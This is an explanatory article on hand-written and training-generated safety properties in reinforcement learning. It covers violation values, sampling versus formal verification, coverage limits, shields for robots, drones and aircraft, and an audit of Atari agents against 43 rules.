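# Hand-written and training-time safety properties in reinforcement learning: how much unsafe behaviour a list can cover

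## Safety properties and how an agent is trained with them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a number after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total over time. Engineers have used this method to train controllers for mobile robots, robotic arms and medical instruments. The drawback in such work is that the agent has to make errors to learn from them. One remedy is a list of safety properties, each of which specifies an action the agent must not take in a certain kind of situation. Experts can write the list before training starts, or the training process can build it from the agent's collisions.

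### A robot, its reward and its cost signal

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, to reach a target without a map in simulated arenas four metres square. At every step the robot receives its state as 13 numbers: 11 distance readings from a laser scanner, plus the distance and heading of the target. Strictly, these numbers are an observation of the state, because a laser does not reveal where a moving obstacle will go next, but researchers working on safety properties mostly treat the two as the same. The robot then takes one of a small set of actions, each of which fixes a forward speed and a turning speed. An attempt lasts at most 500 steps.

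The reward grades each step. It is 1 when the robot reaches the target. At every other step it is the distance by which the robot has come closer, minus a small constant that makes detours unprofitable. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t. The discount factor γ is below 1, so early rewards count for more than late ones. E is the average over the courses an attempt can take.

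In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple function. A very common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The last layer has one node per action, and the robot takes the action whose node has the highest value, except when it explores at random during training. Training makes many small changes to the weights.

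This reward has no term for obstacles. In some of the simulated arenas, the robot can drive through obstacles and gets more reward for doing so than for going around them. The environment therefore also returns a cost signal, typically 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

A penalty method subtracts the cost from the reward, so the designer has to decide how much progress a collision cancels out. A constrained method keeps cost and reward separate and maximises the reward among policies whose expected total cost stays under a set limit. The usual technique, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit back into a penalty whose weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. Marchesini and colleagues prefer plain penalties, partly because constrained methods usually train an additional estimator to predict future cost, and partly because a badly chosen limit makes training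 too permissive or too restrictive. They also argue that a penalty can leave the best policy of the original task unchanged, but this argument is weaker than it looks, because a footnote excepts navigation, where a safe robot has to go round obstacles it would otherwise cross.

A cost of 0 or 1 carries little information, whichever method uses it. A collision marks one state and one action as unsafe but leaves the neighbouring states unmarked, so the agent has to collide many more times in nearly the same place before it can estimate the danger well. In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) say this is why existing methods need too much experience and why the estimates of future cost they rely on make training brittle.

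### The form of a safety property

A safety property marks a whole region at once. It has a pre-condition, which is the region of states to which it applies, and a forbidden action. Marchesini and colleagues write "obstacle close in front, do not go forward" like this:

| Part of the property | Content |
|---|---|
| Front laser reading, x₅ | between 0 and 0.05 |
| The other ten laser readings, x₀ to x₄ and x₆ to x₁₀ | between 0 and 1 |
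| Distance and heading of the target, x₁₁ and x₁₂ | between −1 and 1 |
| Forbidden action | number 4, forward |

Laser readings are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so an interval of 0 to 1 excludes nothing, and neither does an interval of −1 to 1 for the target. The property therefore restricts only the front reading. If that reading is 0.05 or less, the robot must not move forward, wherever the target is and whatever is to the sides.

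Marchesini and colleagues got the 0.05 by measuring how much scaled distance the TurtleBot3 needs to turn at top speed and still miss an obstacle ahead. The idea goes back to *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021), which gives a hypothetical example in metres. If a vehicle at maximum speed needs 0.07 m to turn away from an obstacle on its right, the pre-condition for that obstacle runs from 0 to 0.07. A faster vehicle would need a wider interval because it travels further while turning. Anyone writing a property by hand needs this kind of knowledge for each robot and each task.

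How much a property covers depends just as much on the intervals for the remaining inputs. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives a much narrower version of the same rule for a robot with five laser readings. The front reading lies between 0 and 0.05, its two neighbours between 0.03 and 0.08, and the outermost two between 0.95 and 1, while the target can be anywhere. This describes an obstacle ahead with open space to the far left and far right. The version with 11 readings covers one twentieth of all possible input values, while the version with five covers 0.05 to the fifth power, or about three in ten million. Most combinations of readings never occur in a real room, so these shares do not measure danger, but they show how easily a rule that sounds general in English can cover very few inputs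 when written as intervals.

Both 2023 papers express the other half of the property, "do not choose this action", as an inequality in which the forbidden action's output lies below every other output. Taken literally, that requires the forbidden action to have the lowest value of all. But a robot that takes the highest-valued action will avoid the forbidden one as long as at least one alternative has a higher value. Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (2026), gives the newest full account of the method and writes the condition in this weaker form. The procedure that Marchesini and colleagues actually ran also counts a violation only when the forbidden action has the highest value.

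### The violation value

A network can respect a property in one part of the pre-condition and break it in another. The violation value is the fraction of the pre-condition, by size, where the network chooses the forbidden action. Corsi and colleagues, who introduced this measure, call it the violation rate.

Suppose a toy network receives only the front reading x and chooses between two actions, forward, with a value of 20x, and left, with a constant value of 0.6. The pre-condition is that x lies between 0 and 0.05. Forward has the higher value whenever x exceeds 0.03, so the network violates the property on 0.02 of the interval's 0.05 width, and the violation value is 0.4. Sampling can estimate this value without algebra. If the five sampled states are 0.004, 0.013, 0.022, 0.036 and 0.047, the network goes forward on two of them, so the estimate is also 0.4. Another five states could easily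 have given 0.2 or 0.6.

With more inputs the algebra becomes impractical, but sampling still works. In an example by Marzari, a network takes five laser readings and chooses between forward, left and right, and forward is forbidden. The example uses two states that satisfy the pre-condition. In the first, the outputs for forward, left and right are 1, 3 and 2, so the robot turns left. In the second, they are 4, 2 and 3, so the robot drives forward, toward the obstacle. One violation in two states gives an estimated violation rate of 0.5.

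During training, the calculation starts when the robot is in a state inside at least one pre-condition. The program draws a fixed number of random states from each pre-condition that contains the robot's state, passes them through the current network, and computes the fraction in which the forbidden action has the highest value. This fraction estimates how often the network would choose the forbidden action across the surrounding region, without the robot having to visit the sampled states or collide again.

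That grade then enters the objective as a penalty:

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) − Z ]

The policy is π, E is now the average over attempts made with that policy, and γ and r are as before. Z is the penalty. If Z is the cost signal, the agent loses a fixed amount for each collision. If Z is the violation value, the loss depends on how much of the dangerous region the policy still gets wrong, and it shrinks as the network improves, even if the robot has not met that obstacle again. The designer has to judge how large Z should be relative to the reward. With the cost signal, Marzari uses a penalty of 1, because smaller penalties gave the reward more weight and led to more unsafe behaviour.

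The violation measure gives equal weight to every state in the pre-condition, including those the robot never reaches, so a value of 0.4 does not mean that the robot crashes in 40% of its attempts. Corsi and colleagues illustrated the difference with CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. The trained network broke a property only in states it had rarely met in 10,000 attempts. They take this as a reason to measure violations, since ordinary testing would probably have missed those states.

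The two quantities seem to move together. The same paper compares six networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid one another. All six earned the maximum reward, but they differed in how often they broke two rules: never to turn left towards a close intruder on the left, and never to turn right towards one on the right. The estimated collision rate was 14.21% for the network with a violation value of about 50%, 5.04% at about 20%, and 0.72% at about 5%. The collision rate fell at each step down in violation value, although six networks, picked from a larger pool for their spread of violation values, are a small sample.

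### Why training relies on samples

Computing the exact violation value requires formal verification, a mathematical check of the network's decision at every point of a region. ProVe, the tool Corsi and colleagues built for this, feeds the entire pre-condition into the network as ranges instead of single numbers and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain each output. If the forbidden action's range lies entirely below that of some other action, the property holds everywhere in the region. If it lies entirely above all the others, the network violates the property everywhere in the region.

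Usually the ranges overlap, so they don't show whether the property holds. ProVe then splits the region in two and recalculates the ranges for each half, which come out narrower. In a small example from the paper, one split narrows an output's range from 6–56 to 8–54. ProVe keeps splitting until it has a result for every piece or reaches a preset precision, which for the robot is the precision of its laser scanner. The number of pieces can double with each round.

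*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of networks with ReLU nodes is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that every known algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the ReLU nodes, each of which either passes its sum on or returns zero. Once a solver has fixed which nodes do which, the rest is linear arithmetic that a computer handles easily. But n nodes allow 2ⁿ such patterns, and a solver may have to go through all of them, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. Even the modest network in the navigation robot of Marzari and colleagues, with two hidden layers of 64 nodes, has 2¹²⁸ patterns, a number with 39 digits.

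Checking a network typically takes less time than in the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm first sets aside the ReLU conditions, then returns only to those that turn out to matter. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, including that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Hours of computing may be acceptable for checking a finished network, but a training loop has to repeat the check many times on a network that keeps changing.

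Many verifiers report only whether an unsafe state exists. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) objects that a yes or no is not informative enough to improve training. A penalty needs the size of the unsafe part. Computing that size is a counting problem, which the paper classifies as #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

Marchesini and colleagues measured how much accuracy sampling loses in exchange for speed. They took ten networks from random points in training and computed the violation value of three hand-written properties, first with ProVe and then with samples of different sizes.

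| Property | ProVe | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle close in front, do not go forward | 81.48% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.17% |
| Obstacle close to the left, do not turn left | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.63% | 73.65% |
| Obstacle close to the right, do not turn right | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.67% | 73.68% |
| Mean violation value | 76.53% | 76.00% | 76.13% | 76.17% |
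| Mean computing time | about 2 min 37 s | about 0.053 s | about 0.056 s | about 0.060 s |

With 10,000 samples the mean is 0.36 percentage points off, and the calculation is about 2,600 times faster. A thousand such calculations would take one minute with sampling and nearly two days with ProVe. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 adds almost no time, because the software passes all the samples through the network in a single batch.

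The table is a little kind to the small samples, since each figure is an average over ten networks. A single estimate from 100 states has a standard error of about four percentage points when the true value is near 76%. With 10,000 states the error is about 0.4 points, which is plenty for a penalty. Marzari also derives a guarantee that holds whatever the true value is. To come within an error ε of it, with a chance of at most δ of missing, it is enough to draw

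m ≥ (3/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

states. For an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence that makes about 6,360.

Sampling fails on very rare violations. If a network violates a property in one hundred-thousandth of the states its pre-condition covers, a sample of 10,000 random states will miss the fault about nine times in ten. This hardly matters for the penalty, because such a small violation value would barely change the reward, but it matters a good deal for any claim that the finished robot is safe. Marchesini and colleagues, like Marzari, return to formal verification after training.

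### Coverage

All of these methods depend on the list. If no pre-condition covers the robot's state, the program has nothing to sample and the penalty is zero, however close the wall is. Formal verification does not help, because it checks the network only inside the regions that the properties describe. A shield, which blocks forbidden actions while the robot acts, does not help either if it uses the same list.

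The 15 properties commonly used as a benchmark for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks evidently don't cover every dangerous encounter. One network in Corsi and colleagues' study satisfied all 15, yet its estimated collision rate was still 0.56%. That was not far below the 0.72% of a network that broke the two simple left and right rules in about 5% of the region where they apply. The researchers estimated both rates by comparing each network's choices with the correct ones in a set of dangerous encounters.

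Coverage is the share of the unsafe state-action pairs an agent can reach that fall under at least one property on the list. The violation value, by contrast, measures how well a policy respects the listed properties. A list with rules for obstacles in front, to the left and to the right does not cover a moving obstacle that comes from behind, so a robot could reach a violation value of zero and still be hit from behind every time. When Marzari and colleagues set their robot among moving obstacles, they gave it laser readings all the way round and added properties for the rear to the hand-written list. This gap was easy to fix because it was obvious. In general, nobody can calculate coverage for a realistic task, because counting all the unsafe pairs would require the knowledge that the list is supposed to supply. Most evidence about coverage is therefore indirect and comes from accidents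 that no listed property covered.

An expert can forbid an action before the robot has ever tried it, but must foresee the situation and know the robot well enough to specify the property in numbers. A training process that adds a new property after each collision does not need this foresight. However, it needs a collision for every property, and the accidents an agent has during training may not resemble the ones it would have later. Theory can partly answer how much unsafe behaviour each kind of list covers and whether the two together cover more, but the rest can only be learned by training agents and studying their failures.

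## Why a complete list cannot be written for a complex environment

In their 2023 paper on robot navigation, Marzari and colleagues review earlier studies that each used three to five hand-written safety properties, all general rules such as not turning right when something is close on the right. They call an exhaustive list impractical wherever the scene changes, because whoever writes it would have to know in advance whether obstacles move and what shape they have. They don't prove this, but a rough count gives an idea of how much work such a list would take.

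### Counting the situations

The robot in that paper has 21 laser readings spread over a full circle, two numbers for the target's position, and six actions. Splitting each laser reading into ten bands gives 10²¹ combinations. Ten bands each for the target's distance and heading bring the total to 10²³ states, and with six actions there are 6 × 10²³ state-action pairs. An expert who judged a billion pairs a second would need 19 million years to judge them all.

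Ten bands are also too few. The rule about obstacles in front applies to readings up to 0.05, which is half of the lowest band, so that band would mix dangerous distances with acceptable ones. Bands of 0.05 give 20²¹ combinations of readings, or about 2 × 10²⁷.

One property can cover an enormous number of combinations, so these numbers alone don't rule out a complete list. A complete list is easy to write if it can forbid safe actions too. For example, one of the robot's six actions is to stand still, and a list that forbids the other five everywhere would prevent every collision with a fixed obstacle. But the robot would never reach its destination. It is much harder to write a list that covers the unsafe actions and leaves the robot enough safe ones to get there.

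### Narrow and broad pre-conditions

The broader of the two published versions of "do not go forward" bounds only the front laser reading and covers 5% of the possible combinations of laser readings. The narrower version bounds all five readings and covers about 3 in 10 million. Filling the region that the broad property covers alone would take 20⁴, or 160,000, narrow properties on a robot with five lasers, and about 10²⁶ on the robot with 21. Anyone who wants coverage from a list of reasonable length therefore has to write broad properties.

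Wider pre-conditions also help in training. Marchesini and colleagues trained one set of robots with pre-conditions of the same fixed width for every input, and another with pre-conditions that allowed any target position. The second set did better, though both did better than robots trained with a plain collision penalty. This makes sense, since hitting a wall is usually just as unsafe wherever the target is.

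Broad properties also forbid safe actions. The limit of 0.05 assumes top speed, so on a robot that can choose its speed, the same rule would forbid a slow approach that could still stop in time. It also rules out the last stretch to a target close to a wall.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the drawbacks of such caution. Their robot has 23 laser beams and can choose any speed and turning angle within its limits. One of their rules forbids every right turn when any beam reads below its threshold. They calculated the thresholds for the sharpest turn the robot can make, so the rule also blocks gentle turns that would have cleared the obstacle. A shield enforced this rule and similar ones while trained agents drove the robot.

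The caution barely hindered a well-trained agent. Its collision rate fell from 3% to zero, and it still reached the target in 87% of runs. The researchers then removed the same agent's laser data, and it collided in 78% of runs. The shield, which still had the laser data, reduced collisions to zero, but the agent reached its target in only 40% of runs. In many of the others, it swung back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. A further rule against repeating an action in the same place raised the success rate to 47%, and choosing the permitted turn closest to the one the agent had selected raised it to 69%.

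Rules can also combine to forbid every action. With a long memory and a coarse division of the actions, the rule against repetition left the robot with no permitted action at some point in 336 of 500 test runs. With a finer division, this never happened in 500 runs, but a formal check showed that states without a permitted action still existed. Each new prohibition may therefore leave the robot with no permitted action in some state.

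The volume percentages do not measure danger, because they treat all combinations of readings as equally likely. If they were, at least one of the 21 beams would read 0.05 or less in 66% of states, so the robot would be almost touching something two thirds of the time. In a real room, neighbouring beams hit the same wall, so their readings rise and fall together. If the room is known and nothing in it moves, the robot's position and heading determine all 21 readings. Position and heading are three numbers, and dividing each into a hundred bands gives a million states, which a computer can check one by one. The number of states becomes huge again when the robot has to work in rooms that nobody has described.

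The share of states the robot reaches also depends on its policy. A robot that keeps to the middle of corridors seldom meets the pre-condition of the front rule, while one that cuts corners often does. A narrow property for a doorway on every route could prevent more collisions than a broad one for a corner the robot never visits.

### What readings and intervals leave out

Moving obstacles also make it harder to tell from sensor readings which actions are safe. If an obstacle a short distance ahead is moving away, the robot can safely drive forward, but if it is approaching, driving forward ends in a collision. The laser readings can be identical in both cases. A property that refers only to those readings must forbid driving forward in both cases or allow it in both, so it can cover every unsafe action only by also forbidding some safe ones. Several readings in a row would reveal the obstacle's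 speed, but they would also multiply the number of inputs. Even then, the robot could not foresee every turn, because the moving obstacles in the tests by Marzari and colleagues head for random positions. Standing still is no longer a safe fallback either, since an obstacle can run into a stationary robot.

Fixed obstacles can also go undetected. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained a robot with seven laser beams 30 degrees apart. Half a metre from the robot, neighbouring beams are 26 cm apart, and a chair leg fits easily between them. They acknowledge that their requirements "may not encompass all potential collisions". Kim and colleagues attribute a few collisions that remained in their tests to such gaps. These occurred in about 1% of runs by the agent without laser data. They suggest adding more beams, which would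 help, but each additional beam multiplies the number of combinations.

In some states more than one action is unsafe. A robot in a corner may have to avoid both going forward and turning left, and each prohibition needs its own property. With six actions, a state has 64 possible sets of forbidden actions, including the empty set. Marchesini and colleagues saw more states with several unsafe actions as training went on. They cite these states as a reason to keep hand-written properties, since a property made from a collision forbids only the action the robot took.

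For some robots, dangerous states can't be described as intervals of sensor values at all. One short laser reading is often enough to signal danger for a wheeled robot, but whether a knee angle is dangerous for a four-legged robot depends on the other joints, how fast they are moving and which feet are on the ground.

A simplified case with two quantities shows the difficulty. Suppose the robot's lean and tipping speed both run from 0 to 1, and it falls whenever their sum exceeds 1. The unsafe states form a triangle, but a pre-condition made of two intervals is a rectangle. The largest rectangle that fits inside the triangle covers half of it. Nine well-placed rectangles cover 90% and 99 cover 99%, but no finite number can cover the whole triangle without including some safe states. More joints make the problem far worse. Marzari and colleagues give four-legged robots as an example where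 writing properties by hand could be unfeasible. For a simulated drone, Marchesini and colleagues used only properties generated during training.

Formulas can do better than intervals. Kim and colleagues use one for each forward beam:

if ℓ · |cos θ| ≤ W/2, then a + H < ℓ · |sin θ|

Here ℓ is the laser reading, θ the angle of the beam after the robot has turned, W the width of the robot, a the length of the forward step, and H an offset for the position of the laser. The condition on the left is true when the obstacle is in the robot's path, and in that case the step must end before the obstacle. This formula covers every distance and every length of step, which no list of intervals could do. But it works only because the researchers can calculate exactly where the robot will be after a step, which is much easier for a robot with wheels than for one with legs.

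### Never collide

A good reply to all of this is that "never collide" is a complete specification in two words. It covers the chair leg between the laser beams and the person approaching from behind, and it stays the same length however many sensors the robot has. Corsi, Amir and colleagues write it as □¬COLLIDE in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The □ means "at every step" and the ¬ means "not".

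*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines this kind of specification more generally. A rule is a safety specification if every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. The rule can concern a single moment, for example that a water tank must never hold less than one litre, or a stretch of time, for example that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

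On this view, the list gets long when someone translates the specification into safety properties. The specification describes an outcome, whereas a safety property describes an action in a region of states, so someone has to work out which actions lead to the outcome. An engineer can know what must not happen and still be unable to list every way it could. Critics of hand-written lists sometimes blur this distinction between outcomes and actions.

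But a robot has to choose actions, so someone has to translate a rule about outcomes into a rule about actions. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Its controller has to slow it down long before the edge, while nothing has gone wrong yet. The rule "never drive off the cliff" doesn't specify where braking must start. That point depends on the car's speed and brakes, and someone has to calculate it.

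### Working backwards from a crash

A computer can do the calculation if it has a model of the environment, which describes the states that can follow each action. The result is a shield. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain the method with a delivery drone on a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F. Some cells contain buildings, and a southwest wind can push the drone off course. The specification is that the drone must not crash into a building. To get an absolute guarantee, they treat the wind as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome for the drone.

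In the part of the grid that they work through, the drone flies north or east, and 5A and 5B are crashes. If it flies north from 4A, it arrives in 4B or, when the wind diverts it, in 5B. If it flies east, it arrives in 5A or 5B. The algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. It marks the unsafe states, 5A and 5B.
2. It looks for states from which the wind can force the drone into a marked state, whichever action the drone takes. 4A is one of them, because a move north and a move east can both end in 5B. The algorithm marks 4A as dangerous.
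3. It repeats the search with the longer list. From 3A, a move east can end in 4A and a move north can end in 4B, so 3A becomes dangerous as soon as 4B is.
4. It stops when a round adds no new states. From every state that is still unmarked, the drone has at least one action that leads to another unmarked state, whatever the wind does.

The shield then allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. In effect, the algorithm has produced a complete list of safety properties for the model, including prohibitions that apply several moves before a crash. It did so without anyone having to foresee the individual accidents and without the drone having to crash first.

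Könighofer and colleagues also tested a shield in a grid with a second drone, which they modelled as trying to cause a collision. The learning agent with the shield never broke the safety rule, even during training. An agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward, but it took much longer and collided many times while learning.

### The price of a model

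The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but the size of the model grows exponentially with the number of quantities in it. Könighofer and colleagues put the current limit at billions of states. Leaving out quantities that have no bearing on safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, makes the model smaller. For the laser robot, dropping the target reduces 10²³ states to 10²¹, but these remaining combinations of laser readings are still about a trillion times more than the limit.

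Marchesini and colleagues objected in 2023 that most shields for deep reinforcement learning had worked only in simple grid worlds. That objection is weaker now, because the shields of Kim and colleagues and of Corsi, Amir and colleagues handle continuous sensor readings by using formulas instead of a table of states. However, experts wrote those formulas, so these shields still enforce a hand-written list. The collision rules of Kim and colleagues also cover only the next step, which would not be enough for a vehicle that needs several steps to brake.

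A shield also takes computing time. Corsi, Amir and colleagues found that checking every action slowed their agents by a factor of 31 to 40, although the shield changed fewer than 9% of the actions on average. Their method reduces the slowdown by using the shield only in regions where verification has not shown the agent to be safe.

The more basic limitation is that the guarantee holds only for the model, which can leave out causes just as a list can leave out situations. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment can do. They note that a model that is faithful and still precise enough to be useful is hard to obtain. In the drone example, the model includes only wind from the southwest, so a gust from the north could blow the drone into a wall from a cell that the algorithm left unmarked. Könighofer and colleagues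 add that a shield cannot make up for a camera that misidentifies an object.

The difficulty remains when the model is learned from experience, because the safety proof in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) applies only once there is enough training data to build a correct model.

A designer can guard against omissions by assuming the worst about the environment, but then the shield forbids more. In some environments no action is safe against every possible event, so an absolute shield cannot exist. The alternative is to accept a small risk. Könighofer and colleagues tried this with a drone in a grid where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing it at each move. They limited the risk of a crash within 20 steps to zero, 3% or 5%. With the limit at zero, the drone took a long way round the buildings and earned less reward. With 3% or 5%, it flew between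 the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward, but it also crashed more.

A shield that enforces a risk limit of this kind can still let the total risk exceed the limit. In another of their examples, a risky action has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could still behave safely afterwards. An agent that takes the risk all four times has a 34% chance of disaster.

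### Where a complete list is possible

An infinite number of states does not by itself rule out a complete list. Kim and colleagues also tested their shield on four simulated agents that had to cross to opposite sides of a map while keeping a minimum distance from each other. Positions and movements were continuous, but the agents could observe everything that mattered and the researchers knew exactly how the agents moved. Agents that had never learned to keep their distance broke the rule in 35% to 49% of runs without the shield and in none with it. Their success rate rose from between 53% and 66% to at least 93% with the shield. Kim and colleagues attribute this to full observability, which let them cover every possible source of collision.

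A complete list is also easier to write for an agent with a simple body. In one test by Corsi, Amir and colleagues, a single agent moves in one of four directions at a time and has a distance sensor for each. One rule is enough for this agent, which is never to take a step longer than the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. They make no such claim for their laser robot, which can drive and turn at the same time.

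Aircraft collision avoidance is a harder case but still manageable, because the ACAS Xu system has only seven inputs. Its designers used a model to compute a large table of rules, which others compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. Researchers usually test these networks against properties such as "turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching". Bak and Tran (2022) explain in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that networks that satisfy such properties can still let two aircraft collide, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft responds and what advice it gets next.

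They therefore worked backwards, much as in the drone example, starting from all positions in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left. For each position, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept the states in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the path reached a starting position with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart.

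This analysis found cases where the original networks do lead to a collision, even though it assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. With tighter limits on the speed of the controlled aircraft, Bak and Tran proved that a version with rounded inputs was safe. They could check directly for collisions, at least under those assumptions, because the system has seven inputs and its equations of motion are known.

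A complete list of safety properties is realistic when a few quantities describe the state, the agent can observe all of them, and someone knows how they change. The list is useful only if it also leaves the agent a safe action in every state it can reach. A robot among fixed shelves in a mapped warehouse might meet these conditions, but one navigating unfamiliar buildings full of people does not, and a legged one is even further from meeting them. For such robots, experts can write broad properties that block the obvious accidents and some harmless movements, but the list will have gaps.

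## Hand-written lists tested on game-playing agents and a surgical robot

### Forty-three rules for Atari games

One way to test a hand-written list is to check how many of its rules agents obey when they have learned only to earn reward. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) did this with 43 rules for about 30 video games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. Researchers use these games as a benchmark because they can test the same learning method on tasks as different as bowling and steering a submarine. The agent sees the screen, has up to 18 joystick actions, and learns from the score.

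Like "never collide", the rules describe unsafe outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. A program checks each rule while the game runs. For some rules it only has to track the number of lives left. For others it uses the score. In Boxing, for example, the agent is knocked out once its opponent has landed 100 hits. The remaining rules need image processing, such as reading a gauge on the screen. These took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes. Giacobbe and Kroening found it difficult to read the state of the game directly from the console's working memory, even for simple rules, although that memory is only 128 bytes.

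They identified two groups of rules that an agent should find easy, or at least necessary, to follow. A rule is "shallow" if every violation results from something the agent did in the ten frames before it. In Assault, the player shoots at alien ships and loses a life if the gun overheats from firing too often. The rule against overheating is shallow because the player can always hold fire just before the gun gets too hot.

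A rule is "minimal" if an agent that breaks it cannot reach 10% of a human reference score. In Bowling, the rule against missing all the pins is minimal. It is not shallow, because the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses.

Many of the other rules are much harder to satisfy. One rule for Bowling counts every throw that isn't a strike as unsafe, and nearly every human bowler would break it too. Giacobbe and Kroening call their choice of rules "highly subjective", but they believe a highly reliable agent should always satisfy all 43.

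### Results of the audit

They tested seven agents trained with five well-known algorithms: DQN, A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow. None of the agents had been trained with the rules.

The games and the agents are deterministic, so the same start always leads to the same course of play. To vary the start, the researchers let each game run for 0 to 29 steps before the agent took over, which gave 30 runs of up to five minutes each. An agent satisfied a rule only if none of its 30 runs contained an unsafe state. The researchers left out other common sources of randomness, such as randomly repeating a quarter of the agent's actions. The check therefore shows with certainty whether an agent broke a rule in these 30 runs, but not whether it would break the rule in others.

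All seven agents violated 24 of the 43 rules, and only 4 rules held for every agent. Of the 301 combinations of agent and rule, 72 passed, just under a quarter. Three of the four rules that held for every agent were minimal. This is expected, because an agent can't score well in Bowling while missing all the pins, so training for score also teaches it to obey that rule. Training for score does much less to teach a rule that an agent can break and still score well. For example, all the agents overheated the gun in Assault, although a short pause would have prevented it.

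Agents with higher scores also tended to have more safe runs, with a correlation of 0.69. But even the best algorithm had violations in more than half of its runs.

The paper's conclusion describes the violations as relatively rare, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The DQN agent, for example, broke 26 of the rules in all 30 of its runs. The discrepancy may be because one unsafe moment in five minutes is enough to fail a run, so an agent can play safely almost all the time and still fail every run.

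### A shield with three steps of foresight

Giacobbe and Kroening then added a shield. Shields usually need a model of the environment, but here the emulator, the program that imitates the console, can serve as a perfect one. Before each action, the shield simulates the next few steps of the game. It blocks every action that has no safe continuation and picks the one the agent ranks highest among the rest. If no action has a safe continuation, the agent keeps its original choice.

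A look-ahead of three steps was enough to repair all the violated rules that the researchers considered simple. Their detailed results, for the DQN and IQN agents, use a look-ahead of five steps, which made both agents satisfy all the shallow rules without further training. The average score rose only slightly. Giacobbe and Kroening see this as one reason ordinary training had not removed the violations, since removing them would have earned little extra reward.

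The same shield did not help with most of the harder rules. With or without it, the DQN agent broke 26 rules in every run and the IQN agent broke 21. Looking further ahead soon takes too much computation, because 18 actions give 5,832 possible sequences of three steps, about 1.9 million of five, and more than three trillion of ten. The program saves time by searching for alternatives only when the agent's own plan fails, but this would not let it look ahead the hundreds of frames between a bad throw and the missed pins.

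### What the audit cannot measure

The agents had learned from the score alone, so their failures are evidence against relying on reward, not against hand-written lists. The share of broken rules doesn't measure coverage either, because it depends on how strict the rules are. Giacobbe and Kroening could have made the agents look worse by adding ten rules as strict as the one about strikes, or better by adding ten minimal ones. Each game has only one or two rules, so most of the things that can go wrong have no rule of their own.

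"Never lose a life" is a partial exception. It detects every fatal accident, including kinds nobody anticipated, because the console records each lost life whatever the cause. A robot gets a comparable signal only from collisions it can detect. An unsafe event that doesn't reduce the agent's lives or score appears in the audit only if someone has written a rule for it.

The five algorithms date from 2015 to 2018, and there doesn't seem to be a similarly broad audit of newer agents. The nearest recent result is from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a much smaller test of agents that can slip into lava in a small grid world. The agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. Shields with a risk threshold of 1% or 0.1% prevented most violations, and the agents using them reached a high reward early. This is consistent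 with the Atari results, but two or three simple environments can't show how common the problem is.

### Replacing the emulator with a learned model

A shield that needs a perfect emulator is of little use for controlling a robot. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) kept the expert labels for unsafe states but replaced the emulator with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the game will continue.

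At every step, the shield uses the world model to generate 512 possible futures of 15 steps each. Another network estimates the danger beyond that point, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play. The agent keeps control only if at least 99% of the futures are safe. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

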